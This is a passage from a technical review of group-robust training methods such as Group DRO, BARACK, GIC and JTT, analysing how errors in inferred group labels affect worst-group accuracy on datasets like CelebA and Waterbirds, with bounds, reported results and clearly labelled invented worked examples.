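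| U-MNIST | 0.54% | 12.3% | 23 | 1.7 points |
| U-CIFAR10 | 0.56% | 32.1% | 57 | 2.5 points |

The bound is uninformative on all four datasets, and $r/q$ doesn't correctly rank them by how much accuracy BARACK lost. U-CIFAR10 has by far the largest ratio, but BARACK lost less than half as much accuracy there as on CelebA.

Part of the reason is that the theorem allows errors between any two groups. BARACK's predictor knows the class, so on CelebA only blond women can enter the pseudo-group "blond men". With an error rate of at most $r$ on each blond group, the ratio of added women to correctly labeled men is at most

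$$\frac{r \times 22{,}880}{(1-r) \times 1{,}387} = 16.5 \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

This ratio reaches 1 at $r = 5.7\%$, the share of men in the blond class. Knowing the class therefore raises the limit almost sevenfold, but the limit is still well below the predictor's error rate of 14.1%.

The theorem's weakness at high error rates partly reflects a real problem. If errors occurred at rate $q$ in every group and all of them entered the smallest one, about half of its pseudo-group would be examples from other groups. The theorem is pessimistic mainly because it allows these examples to have any loss up to $B$.

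### A weaker bound than for the annotated samples alone

Theorem 1 depends on the predictor's error rate, which in turn depends on the number $m$ of annotated samples. Corollary 1 combines the two, assuming that some predictor in the chosen family identifies every group perfectly. This gives BARACK's basic version its rate of $1/(q\sqrt m)$, apart from logarithmic factors. For comparison, Lemma 1 in the paper covers a developer who discards all unannotated samples and runs Group DRO on the $m$ annotated ones. Its bound is of order

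$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}}$$

The bound for BARACK is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$. This factor is about 11 on CelebA, although Sohoni and colleagues call the bound "slightly weaker". With 993 annotated samples, BARACK's expression is 3.7 and the other is 0.34. A developer would need about 117 times as many annotations to reduce BARACK's expression to 0.34.

The difference arises because errors on the large groups determine how contaminated the smallest group is. A random sample of $m$ annotations contains about $q_{g'} m$ members of group $g'$, so the error rate on that group is of order $1/\sqrt{q_{g'} m}$, or about $1/\sqrt m$ for a group that makes up nearly all the data. Even if only that group's errors enter the smallest group, dividing them by the smallest group's share $q$ gives $1/(q\sqrt m)$. In Lemma 1, the smallest group contains no samples from other groups, and its loss is uncertain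 only because it has just $qm$ annotated samples.

In the experiments, BARACK always did better than Group DRO on the annotated samples alone, although the two theoretical results, read literally, would favor discarding the unannotated data. The results don't contradict the experiments, because both are upper bounds with unspecified constants, and a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller loss. But this part of the theory doesn't explain the advantage of pseudo-labels, so the case for them depends on the experiments.

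### Errors unrelated to the classifier's loss

Corollary 3 replaces the worst case with the much more favorable assumption that, once a sample's true group is known, the predictor's output gives no further information about the classifier's loss on it. For example, blond men whom the predictor mistakes for women must be exactly as hard to classify, on average, as other blond men. The assumption must hold for every classifier that training could produce.

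Under this assumption, Sohoni and colleagues write the expected loss of pseudo-group $g$ as a mixture:

$$\mathbb E[\ell \mid \hat g = g] = (1-a)\, L_g(\theta) + a\, L_{\text{avg}}(\theta), \qquad a = \frac{P(\text{true group} \ne g \mid \hat g = g)}{P(\text{true group} \ne g)}$$

Here $L_g$ is the expected loss on the true group and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average loss over all data. With perfect labels, $a$ is 0 and Group DRO minimizes the right objective. With random labels, $a$ is 1, every pseudo-group is a random sample of the whole dataset, and Group DRO becomes ordinary training. Intermediate error rates give an objective between the two.

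By the corollary, BARACK's worst-group loss exceeds that of the classifier with the lowest average loss (the ERM classifier) by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt{qn}$. The argument is simplest when $a$ is the same for all groups. Group DRO then minimizes $(1-a)\,\mathcal L_{\text{robust}} + a\, L_{\text{avg}}$. A solution with a higher worst-group loss than the ERM classifier would also have a higher value of this mixture, because its average loss can't be lower. It therefore couldn't be the minimizer.

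But the formula assumes that the outsiders in a pseudo-group resemble the outsiders in the rest of the data. This always holds with two groups, because all outsiders then belong to the same group. In CelebA, the outsiders among the "blond men" are all blond women, so their loss replaces $L_{\text{avg}}$ in the mixture. The value of $a$ also differs between groups, from about 0.62 for blond men to 0.02 for blond women, based on SSA's recalls above.

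As a result, the guarantee can fail even when the errors are unrelated to the loss. In this invented example, the second classifier relies more on gender and labels women "blond" more readily:

| Average loss | ERM classifier | Classifier relying more on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Blond women | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Non-blond women | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Non-blond men | 0.02 | 0.02 |
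| All data | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Pseudo-group "blond men" | 0.262 | 0.254 |

The pseudo-group "blond men" has the highest loss under both classifiers, so Group DRO would select the second, which lowers that loss by doing better on the women in the pseudo-group but is worse on actual blond men. In practice this outcome seems unlikely, since a loss of 0.60 on men leaves far more room for improvement than 0.05 on women. With a classifier that has a loss of 0.30 on men and 0.10 on women, the pseudo-group's loss would be 0.18, lower than under either of the other two. Still, the example shows that "no worse than ERM" isn't guaranteed on data like CelebA.

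A later paper reaches a similar conclusion for simpler training methods. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, study two ways of balancing groups, discarding samples from the larger groups and giving more weight to the smaller ones. They consider two equally common classes and two attribute values, and flip each attribute label with probability $p$. If each of the two minority groups has a true share $\pi_0$, its apparent share is

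$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right)$$

Balancing by the apparent groups leaves each true minority group with a share of

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}$$

With $\pi_0 = 2\%$, the value in their numerical example, the formula gives these shares:

| Wrong attribute labels | Apparent minority share | True minority share after balancing |
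|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 2.0% |

When 5% of the labels are wrong, the minority loses more than half of its share after balancing, because most of the errors move majority samples into the much smaller minority groups. At 50%, balancing has no effect. Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly from the balanced result to that of ERM as the fraction of wrong labels $p$ rises, and never below it. The proof is for a linear classifier trained with squared loss on unlimited data. It assumes that each group has the same symmetric spread around its mean and that the class and attribute vary in unrelated directions.

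On CelebA, sampling SSA's four pseudo-groups equally often would give actual blond men a weight of about 10% instead of 25%. Group DRO can partly compensate by raising the weight of their pseudo-group above 25%, but this can raise the men's own share to at most 39%. The proof by Stromberg and colleagues therefore doesn't show how quickly Group DRO's accuracy would fall.

Human annotations can contain such errors too. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study in which up to 40% of human class labels for images were wrong, and they expect attribute labels to be about as noisy. A developer's annotated set is therefore an imperfect reference for both training the group predictor and measuring its precision.

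### When the predictor and the classifier fail on the same images

Errors in the pseudo-labels are probably related to the loss. The group predictor and the classifier use the same photographs, and often share an architecture and pretraining. Blurred or badly lit photographs may contain too little information for either model. The predictor would then tend to label blond people "woman", because most are women, and the classifier would tend to predict "not blond", because most people aren't blond. A blond man in such a photograph would have a high loss and be in the wrong pseudo-group.

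The relationship is different if the classifier relies on apparent gender. If a blond man looks like a woman to both networks, the predictor labels him "woman", but his loss is low because the classifier associates women with blond hair. A blond woman who looks like a man to both networks is placed in the pseudo-group "blond men" and has a high loss.

The next table compares these cases with unrelated errors. The losses are invented and average 0.60 for blond men and 0.05 for blond women in every column.

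| People and their labels | Unrelated errors | Unclear photographs | Reliance on apparent gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 men labeled "man" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 337 men labeled "woman" | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| 1,670 women labeled "man" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 21,210 women labeled "woman" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Pseudo-group "blond men" | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-group "blond women" | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

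All three columns have the same number of wrong labels, but the effects are very different. When the mislabeled men are the ones in unclear photographs, the pseudo-group "blond men" contains the easier men and has a loss of only 0.19. Suppose training then lowers the loss of the correctly labeled men to 0.10 but doesn't lower the loss of the mislabeled men. Both blond pseudo-groups would have a loss of 0.07, so Group DRO would treat them as balanced, even though the loss on actual blond men would be 0.37. Accuracy on annotated blond men would reveal the problem, as long as the annotations include some unclear photographs.

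In the last column, the wrong labels don't weaken the signal. The pseudo-group's loss is 0.60, the same as with true labels, because the predictor has grouped people by the feature that misleads the classifier. Apparent gender may even be a better basis than actual gender for groups meant to break a shortcut. As training reduced the classifier's reliance on gender, the link between apparent gender and the classifier's errors would weaken, and the women labeled "man" would then dilute the pseudo-group as in the first column.

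A group can also have a high loss for reasons other than a shortcut. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested Group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the class labels flipped in one of the large groups. The model couldn't fit the wrong labels, so that group kept the highest loss, and Group DRO trained on it alone, ignoring the small group, whose labels were clean. Similarly, if a group predictor put majority samples with wrong or ambiguous class labels in one pseudo-group, Group DRO would keep raising that group's weight without helping the minority.

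The loss on pseudo-groups can thus be lower or higher than the loss on true groups. Lokhande and colleagues object to running Group DRO on a single set of inferred groups for this reason. The evidence that real errors are close to random comes from BARACK, where replacing the predictor's errors with random ones at the same rates usually gave similar final accuracy, though not on U-MNIST with few annotations.

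### Guarantees for the true groups

A developer who doesn't want to assume unrelated errors can require a guarantee that holds for any pattern of errors at a given rate. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) provide such guarantees for fairness constraints in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. Their classifier minimizes average loss subject to a condition $g_j(\theta) \le 0$ for every group $j$. For example, the condition may require the share of positive cases the classifier finds in group $j$ to be at most five percentage points below the overall share.

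Their Theorem 1 bounds the harm from imposing the conditions directly on the noisy groups. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of samples in true group $j$ and $\hat p_j$ the distribution in noisy group $j$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most $\gamma_j$, a classifier that meets the condition on the noisy group violates it on the true group by at most $\gamma_j$. The result applies to measures whose values on any two samples differ by at most 1, such as error rates.

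To estimate the distance, Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most the share of the true group that has a wrong label. Their Lemma 1 requires the true and noisy groups to be equally large, and the pseudo-group "blond men" fails this condition, with 2,720 members instead of 1,387. Using the 24% of men with wrong labels as $\gamma_j$ would therefore be a mistake. The two groups have 1,050 people in common, who make up 76% of the true group but only 39% of the pseudo-group. In general, this overlap gives

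$$\gamma_j \le 1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})$$

The distance can be as large as 61% for the group-wise labels, but it is at most 32% for the fixed threshold, because recall is 68% and precision is 72%. By this worst-case measure, the fixed threshold gives better labels, although it finds fewer men.

Wang and colleagues propose two methods that enforce the conditions on the true groups:

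- The distributionally robust method requires condition $j$ to hold for every distribution within distance $\gamma_j$ of the noisy group. The true group is one of them, so the condition holds there too.
- The soft-assignment method uses more information, namely the probability of each true group given each noisy one. It then considers every way of dividing the samples among the true groups that fits these probabilities, and requires the condition to hold for the worst one. The probabilities can come from a small set with both true and noisy labels.

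A calculation for blond men shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of the pseudo-group "blond men" and 95% of the pseudo-group "blond women", with the sizes and precision from above. Accuracy on actual blond men is then:

| Assumption about the errors | Accuracy on blond men |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier's mistakes | 68% |
| Any division that fits the known proportions | At least 46% |
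| Any distribution within a distance of 61% | At least 24% |

The 46% comes from assuming that all 408 mistakes in the pseudo-group "blond men" are on men, and that the classifier is also wrong on all 337 missed men. That leaves 642 of 1,387 correct. A method that guards against this possibility must give up accuracy elsewhere, even if the real figure is close to 68%.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues measured this cost on two tabular datasets. Adult contains census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the groups are white, Black and other. Credit contains the records of credit card clients in Taiwan, with default as the class and three levels of education as the groups. The researchers changed a random share of the group labels and trained linear models. The table shows error rates on the test data:

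| Wrong group labels | Adult: robust | Adult: soft | Credit: robust | Credit: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

With true group labels, the constrained models had error rates of 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit. The distributionally robust method added more than five points to the error rate on Adult when a fifth of the labels were wrong. A model that always gave the more common answer would be wrong on about 24% of Adult and 22% of Credit, so at high noise levels the models that met the guarantees were little more accurate than that. The soft-assignment method raised the error rate much less at noise levels up to 30%, which shows that it helps to know how the noisy groups relate to the true ones.

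Both methods met the fairness conditions on the true groups on average, or missed them by less than the variation between runs. Imposing the conditions directly on the noisy groups kept error rates close to those with true group labels, but violations on the true groups grew with the noise. Because the noise was random, the experiments didn't test loss-related errors, for which a worst-case guarantee is most useful. They also measured fairness conditions, not worst-group accuracy.

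Applying the distributionally robust method to Group DRO would replace each pseudo-group's average loss with the highest average loss within distance $\gamma_j$. With a distance of 61%, 61% of the weight could move to the samples with the highest losses, regardless of their inferred group. As with Worst-off DRO, training would then mainly upweight misclassified samples.

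## Measured effects of group-label errors on worst-group accuracy

BARACK's group predictor recognized fewer than 70% of the airplanes in U-CIFAR10 but at least 85.9% of every group in CelebA. Yet its errors lowered worst-group accuracy more than twice as much on CelebA as on U-CIFAR10. The next table lists the predictor's lowest group recall, with 32 annotations per group, alongside the final accuracies that Sohoni and colleagues report. The last column gives the points lost as a share of the gain of Group DRO with true labels over ERM.

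| Dataset | Lowest group recall | ERM | BARACK | Group DRO, true labels | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.5% | 60.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 1.3 | 4% |
| U-MNIST | 87.7% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 1.7 | 33% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 39.7% | 83.8% | 89.3% | 5.5 | 11% |
| U-CIFAR10 | 67.9% | 88.4% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 2.5 | 29% |

Recall predicts neither of the last two columns. CelebA lost the most points, and U-MNIST lost the largest share of the gain despite having the second-highest recall. One reason is that the datasets differ in how much Group DRO can improve on ERM. On U-CIFAR10, ERM already reaches 88.4% worst-group accuracy, so labels that made Group DRO no better than ERM would lower accuracy by only 8.6 points, compared with almost 50 on CelebA.

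Recall also doesn't measure precision, the share of examples in a pseudo-group that belong there. If BARACK's predictor mislabeled 14.1% of blond women as blond men, matching its highest error rate on any CelebA group, only 27% of the people it labeled blond men would be men. Precision could be even lower on U-CIFAR10, where the predictor's average accuracy is 83.5%. If it mislabeled one in six of the other vehicles, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong vehicle groups, the airplane pseudo-group would include about 660 other vehicles and 139 correctly labeled airplanes.

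So low precision doesn't explain the larger loss on CelebA either. A more likely explanation, though untested, is that the loss depends on which examples are wrongly added to the group. A classifier can label blond women correctly by relying on gender, so when they are added to the "blond men" group, Group DRO puts little pressure on the classifier to give up that shortcut. U-CIFAR10 has no such shortcut, and a ship that looks like an airplane may even help the classifier learn to recognize airplanes.

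Within a single dataset, recall is a better guide to worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues found that final worst-group accuracy rose with the predictor's accuracy as they annotated more samples. But extra annotations also add true labels to the training data and improve validation, so better predictions may not explain the whole rise. U-CIFAR10 is again an exception, since removing the class from the predictor's input lowered final accuracy by up to 11 points but recall by at most 5.

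### Random errors in place of real ones

Sohoni and colleagues also tested whether it matters which samples the predictor gets wrong:

1. For every pair of groups, count how many members of one group BARACK's predictor assigned to the other. These counts form its confusion matrix.
2. Start from the true group labels and flip randomly chosen ones until the counts match.
3. Run Group DRO on the flipped labels, and compare the result with BARACK's.

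Both sets of labels have the same recall and precision, so any difference in worst-group accuracy must come from which samples are mislabeled. The researchers repeated the test with five random seeds for each dataset and annotation budget.

In most settings the two classifiers had similar worst-group accuracy, with BARACK's generally slightly higher. But on U-MNIST with few annotations, the predictor's errors did more harm than random ones, a difference that shrank as annotations increased. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that the predictor's errors are "sufficiently random" for their more favorable theoretical guarantee to hold approximately.

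The comparison favors BARACK's labels, because Sohoni and colleagues chose the training settings for BARACK and reused them for the flipped labels. They suggest that this could explain BARACK's slight advantage. The similar results are also less reassuring, because the flipped labels might have done better than BARACK's with settings chosen for them.

The U-MNIST result is the strongest evidence of harmful errors, because the real labels did worse despite this advantage. This may be because the predictor and the classifier fail on the same badly written digits. U-MNIST is also the only one of the four datasets where both networks start untrained, so with 8 annotations per group the predictor must learn ten digits from 80 images.

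The labels with real errors and the labels with random errors contain equally many errors, so the experiment can't measure how much accuracy Group DRO would gain if there were fewer. The results for the two sets may be similar because both kinds of error lower accuracy by similar amounts.

### Better group inference in GIC

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, tested whether more accurate groups lead to a better classifier. Their method, GIC, uses comparison data with different group proportions in place of annotated examples. It infers the attribute in two steps:

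1. Use an ERM-trained or pretrained network to turn each sample into a list of features.
2. Train a one-layer classifier on these features to output an attribute $\hat a$ by minimizing the loss below.

$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the predicted attribute agrees with the class on the training data. With this term alone, the classifier could just predict the class. The second term, weighted by $\gamma$, favors an attribute whose relation to the class differs between the two datasets. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with less than a quarter in the validation split. The shape of the bird indicates the class equally well in both, so the second term does not favor it. If the comparison data have no class labels, GIC compares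 the distributions of the features instead.

Han and Zou measured GIC's precision and recall on the minority groups. Recall was above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and CMNIST (colored digits). On almost all datasets, GIC had higher precision than two other ways of inferring groups, which were treating the samples that an ERM classifier gets wrong as the minority and using EI, the first stage of EIIL.

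They then trained classifiers on each set of groups with four methods. Subsampling discards samples until all groups are equally large, and upsampling repeats minority samples. Mixup here blends only pairs of samples that share either the class or the attribute, but not both. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA:

| Groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Mixup |
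|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM's errors | 75.6 / 77.2 | 79.4 / 78.5 | 83.8 / 81.5 | 82.1 / 80.6 |
| EI | 77.2 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 82.8 | 81.3 / 84.8 | 85.7 / 84.9 |
| GIC, comparison data with class labels | 80.2 / 82.1 | 83.5 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 87.2 | 86.3 / 89.4 |
| True labels | 89.9 / 87.2 | – | – | 89.2 / 89.3 |

GIC's groups gave the highest worst-group accuracy of the three inferred sets with every training method. Compared with groups based on ERM's errors, they added 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CelebA under Group DRO, and 4.2 and 8.8 points under Mixup. With upsampling on Waterbirds, the gain was only 0.3 points. Some of the baseline figures are identical to the paper's figures for JTT and EIIL as complete methods, so differences in training may account for part of the gains.

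Mixup reached the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA with GIC's inferred groups as with the true ones, while Group DRO fell 9.7 points short on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA. The 86.3% and 89.4% that later papers list for GIC are the Mixup results.

### Which samples GIC mislabels

On CelebA, 91.7% of GIC's errors were women labeled as men, and Han and Zou found that many of these women have short hair or wear hats. The other 8.3% were men labeled as women, mostly men with long hair. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the errors were water backgrounds labeled as land, often with trees or other greenery, and 28.7% were land backgrounds labeled as water.

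This imbalance lowers precision. If the CelebA split also holds among blond people, a recall of 80% would mean about 280 missed men and about 3,070 added women. Only 27% of the pseudo-group "blond men" would then be men, and a recall of 90% would raise this to only 45%. Han and Zou warn that such errors put too many blond women into the estimated minority, which weakens methods that resample the groups.

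They argue that the same errors can help Mixup. Blending a long-haired blond woman with a long-haired blond man leaves the long hair in place, so the classifier can still associate it with the class. Blending her with a short-haired woman whom GIC labels "man" breaks the association. They suggest this may be why Mixup did better with GIC's groups than with true labels on CelebA. But the difference there is 0.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1, and true labels did better on the other three datasets.

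Han and Zou used the group labels of the validation data to decide when to stop training the final classifier, although they present GIC as needing no group labels. Without these labels, accuracy under Group DRO fell from 80.2% to 77.1% on Waterbirds and from 82.1% to 76.7% on CelebA. On CelebA, this loss is slightly larger than the gain from using GIC's groups instead of ERM's errors. A developer with a few annotations may therefore benefit as much from using them to decide when to stop training as from better pseudo-labels.

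*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports a similar result for SpRAy, which clusters maps of influential image regions. Methods trained on SpRAy's labels usually corrected the classifier less than the same methods trained on true labels. The study obtained no reliable SpRAy labels for gender in CelebA.

### Adding noise at a fixed rate

Switching predictors changes recall, precision and which samples are mislabeled all at once. Stromberg and colleagues instead flipped each true attribute label with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. They trained a network with ERM, then refitted only its last layer on half of the validation split. They chose the settings on the other half, which kept its true labels, so the experiment measures the harm from wrong training labels when validation is reliable.

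They compared subsampling with reweighting by the inverse of each group's apparent share. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over repeated random draws of the noise. The second column is the number of majority samples per minority sample within a class. The last column gives the result of balancing only the classes, which requires no group labels.

| Dataset | Ratio | Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Classes only |
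|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | Subsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| | | Reweighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CMNIST | 9 | Subsampling | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| | | Reweighting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| CelebA | 16 | Subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| | | Reweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
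| MultiNLI | 33–44 | Subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| | | Reweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

The same rate of label noise lowers worst-group accuracy more when the minority group is rarer. At 5% noise, the share of examples labeled as minority that truly belong to the minority group is about 68% on CMNIST, 55% on CelebA and 30% for entailment with negation on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, 5% noise removes more than half of the advantage of using group labels over balancing only the classes, and 10% removes nearly all of it. On CMNIST and CelebA, about 40% of the advantage remains even at 20% noise.

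On Waterbirds, noise in the group labels had no clear effect. The validation split is already balanced within each class, so group labels bring no improvement over class balancing that errors could remove. This experiment doesn't show that noise would be harmless on the imbalanced training set. On CivilComments, where group labels also bring no improvement over class balancing, accuracy changed by less than one point.

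The CelebA results are roughly in line with BARACK's. Both methods lost 4.4 points of worst-group accuracy at 15% noise, and BARACK lost 5.5 points with an error rate of up to 14.1%. The agreement may be a coincidence, because BARACK retrains a whole network with Group DRO and its error rate varies between groups.

A second set of runs shows how uncertain these figures are. When Stromberg and colleagues reran subsampling on CelebA to study model averaging, accuracy was 84.1% without noise, 81.6% at 5% noise and 76.4% at 10%. The loss at 10% noise was 7.7 points, compared with 3.1 in the main experiment. Averaging ten models raised accuracy without noise to 87.3%, but it still fell to 79.2% at 10% noise.

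The same experiments indicate when training on noisy group labels becomes worse than training without them. Stromberg and colleagues also propose RAD-UW, which treats the samples that a heavily regularized classifier misclassifies as the minority and gives them more weight. It uses group labels only to choose settings, and reached 83.5% on CelebA. At 5% label noise, RAD-UW beats reweighting but not subsampling on CelebA, and the reverse holds on MultiNLI. At 10% noise, it beats both on both datasets. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that RAD-UW beats methods that train on group labels with as little as 5% noise.

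### Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling under the same errors

Subsampling and reweighting lost similar amounts of worst-group accuracy under the same group-label noise. At 20% noise on CelebA they were 0.1 points apart, though subsampling varied about twice as much from run to run. Reweighting uses all the data and gives steadier results, which matters to a developer who will train only once.

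Stromberg and colleagues did not include Group DRO. The nearest comparison is by Han and Zou, who gave all methods the same inferred groups. With GIC's groups, Group DRO was 3.3 points below subsampling on Waterbirds and 4.0 points below on CelebA, and even further below upsampling. This could mean that Group DRO is more sensitive to wrong labels.

But the average accuracies suggest that training may have shifted little weight toward the minority. With GIC's groups, Group DRO reached 97.2% average accuracy on Waterbirds, almost the same as ERM's 97.3%, whereas with true labels it reached 92.0%. The cause could be the wrong labels or the settings, which Han and Zou took from earlier papers for each method. Group DRO did much better with SSA's inferred groups, so it can work well with imperfect labels. A fair ranking would require running all three methods on the same flipped labels, with settings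 tuned separately for each.

### Errors in the annotations and in the inferred labels

Annotation errors affect the final classifier mostly through the predictor that assigns the pseudo-labels. The method in *SpurCon* (2026) builds a prototype for each attribute value from 10 annotated samples per group, infers the attribute of all other samples from these prototypes, and trains with a contrastive loss. *SpurCon* compares errors in the annotations with errors in the inferred labels by corrupting one or the other on Waterbirds, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and photographs of skin lesions (ISIC 2020).

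Worst-group accuracy was higher with corrupted annotations than with corrupted inferred labels at both noise levels tested. With 20% of the annotations wrong, the method still beat the baseline.

Simple geometry may explain this. Suppose each prototype is the average of 20 annotated samples, and four of the 20 have the wrong attribute. Each prototype then moves about a fifth of the way toward the other, but the midpoint between them stays the same, so most samples remain closest to the correct prototype. By contrast, flipping 20% of the inferred labels directly puts a fifth of the samples in the wrong group. The argument holds only if mistakes are random and equally common for both attribute values. If annotators mistook only short-haired women for men, only one prototype would move, and the midpoint would move with it.

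*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tests the effect of wrong class labels rather than wrong group labels. Its method learns a weight for each sample that has no group label. When the researchers corrupted up to 40% of these samples' class labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave almost all mislabeled minority samples a weight near zero. The researchers assumed that the labels in the group-labeled set were correct, and they advise spending a limited budget on that set's quality.

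### Finding harmful errors

A developer can't run the random-flipping test, because it requires true group labels for the whole training set. But they can use annotated samples that neither model trained on to check whether the predictor's errors are related to the classifier's loss. If annotations are scarce, swapping the training and validation halves makes all of them usable.

The check then compares four sets of people within the blond class. Suppose a developer has annotated all 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women in the CelebA validation split, and the predictor has the recalls of SSA's smallest experiment. The losses and accuracies below are invented:

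| True and predicted gender | Number | Average loss, ERM | Average loss, final classifier | Correct, final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men labeled "man" | 138 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 126 (91%) |
| Men labeled "woman" | 44 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 29 (66%) |
| Women labeled "man" | 210 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 191 (91%) |
| Women labeled "woman" | 2,664 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2,531 (95%) |

The final classifier is right on 85% of all blond men but on only 66% of those the predictor missed. This problem isn't visible in the results for the pseudo-group "blond men", where accuracy is 91% and the average loss is 0.25, compared with 0.40 on actual blond men.

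Under ERM, which uses no group labels, the missed men were barely harder to classify than the others. The gap appeared during robust training, which suggests that wrong labels kept similar men in the training data from getting enough weight. If the missed men had already had a much higher loss under ERM, their photographs would probably be hard for any classifier, and correcting their labels might help less.

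The third row shows that the added women dilute the group, because their ERM loss is close to that of other blond women. Including them would do less damage if their loss were as high as the men's.

The small number of missed men makes this check imprecise. With 44 of them, the 95% interval for the 25-point gap runs from about 11 to 40 points. A set with 32 annotated blond men, as in BARACK's main experiments, would contain only four or five missed men, too few to estimate accuracy on them. At a recall of 76%, a developer needs about 125 annotated blond men to expect 30 missed men, and finding that many requires checking the gender in about 2,200 randomly chosen photographs of blond people.

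With less work, the developer can search for only the errors most likely to do harm. The developer sorts the training photographs in the pseudo-group "blond women" by the final classifier's loss and checks the gender in the 100 or so with the highest loss. Men make up only about 1.6% of this pseudo-group in the example, so finding 20 among 100 photographs would mean that the predictor has labeled as women many of the men on whom the classifier does worst. The search doesn't measure recall, and it can miss men whose labels the classifier has memorized. But each man it finds gets a correct group label for the next round of training.

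## Using the same annotations without pseudo-labels

A developer with a few annotated photographs of blond men in CelebA can use them without inferring the gender of everyone else in the dataset. The developer can use the annotations to choose settings for a method that trains without group labels, train on the annotated photographs alone, or correct only the last layer of a network already trained on all the data. None of these uses involves pseudo-labels, so a group predictor's mistakes can't affect them.

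### Tuning only: Just Train Twice

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop after a few passes through the data.
2. Collect the training samples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each sample in $E$ counting $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

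4. Try several stopping points and values of $\lambda$, and keep the second network with the highest worst-group accuracy on the annotated samples.

Suppose the first network misclassifies 60% of blond men, 10% of blond women and 1% of non-blond people. The error set then has 4,505 members, 832 of them blond men. With $\lambda = 20$, blond men's share of the total weight rises from 0.85% to 6.9%, and blond women's from 14% to 27%. JTT therefore partly rebalances the classes, and it gives blond men much less weight than Group DRO can.

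JTT also depends on the first network misclassifying the right samples. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls during ordinary training, so a network stopped early does better on the worst group than one trained to the end. On U-CIFAR10, where the small group does not contradict any correlation, Sohoni and colleagues measured 89.0% for JTT and 88.4% for ERM, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points for JTT.

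With 5% of the validation split, JTT did worse than SSA by 11.1 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA. The results Nam and colleagues report for larger fractions suggest that JTT's scores depend partly on luck. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 84.0% with 20% of the split but 86.9% with 10%. The 5% sample contains about seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy for that group by 14 points. On CelebA, JTT reached exactly 81.1% with 10%, 20% and 100% of the split, presumably because the same network was selected each time. A different network was selected with the 5% sample, and it happened to classify about two more test photographs of blond men correctly.

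These JTT figures come from a single run. On CelebA with the whole split, Sohoni and colleagues got about three points less for JTT, and LaBonte and colleagues cite 75.6% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. SSA's advantage in that setting may therefore be larger than the 4.5 points above.

### Training only on the annotated samples

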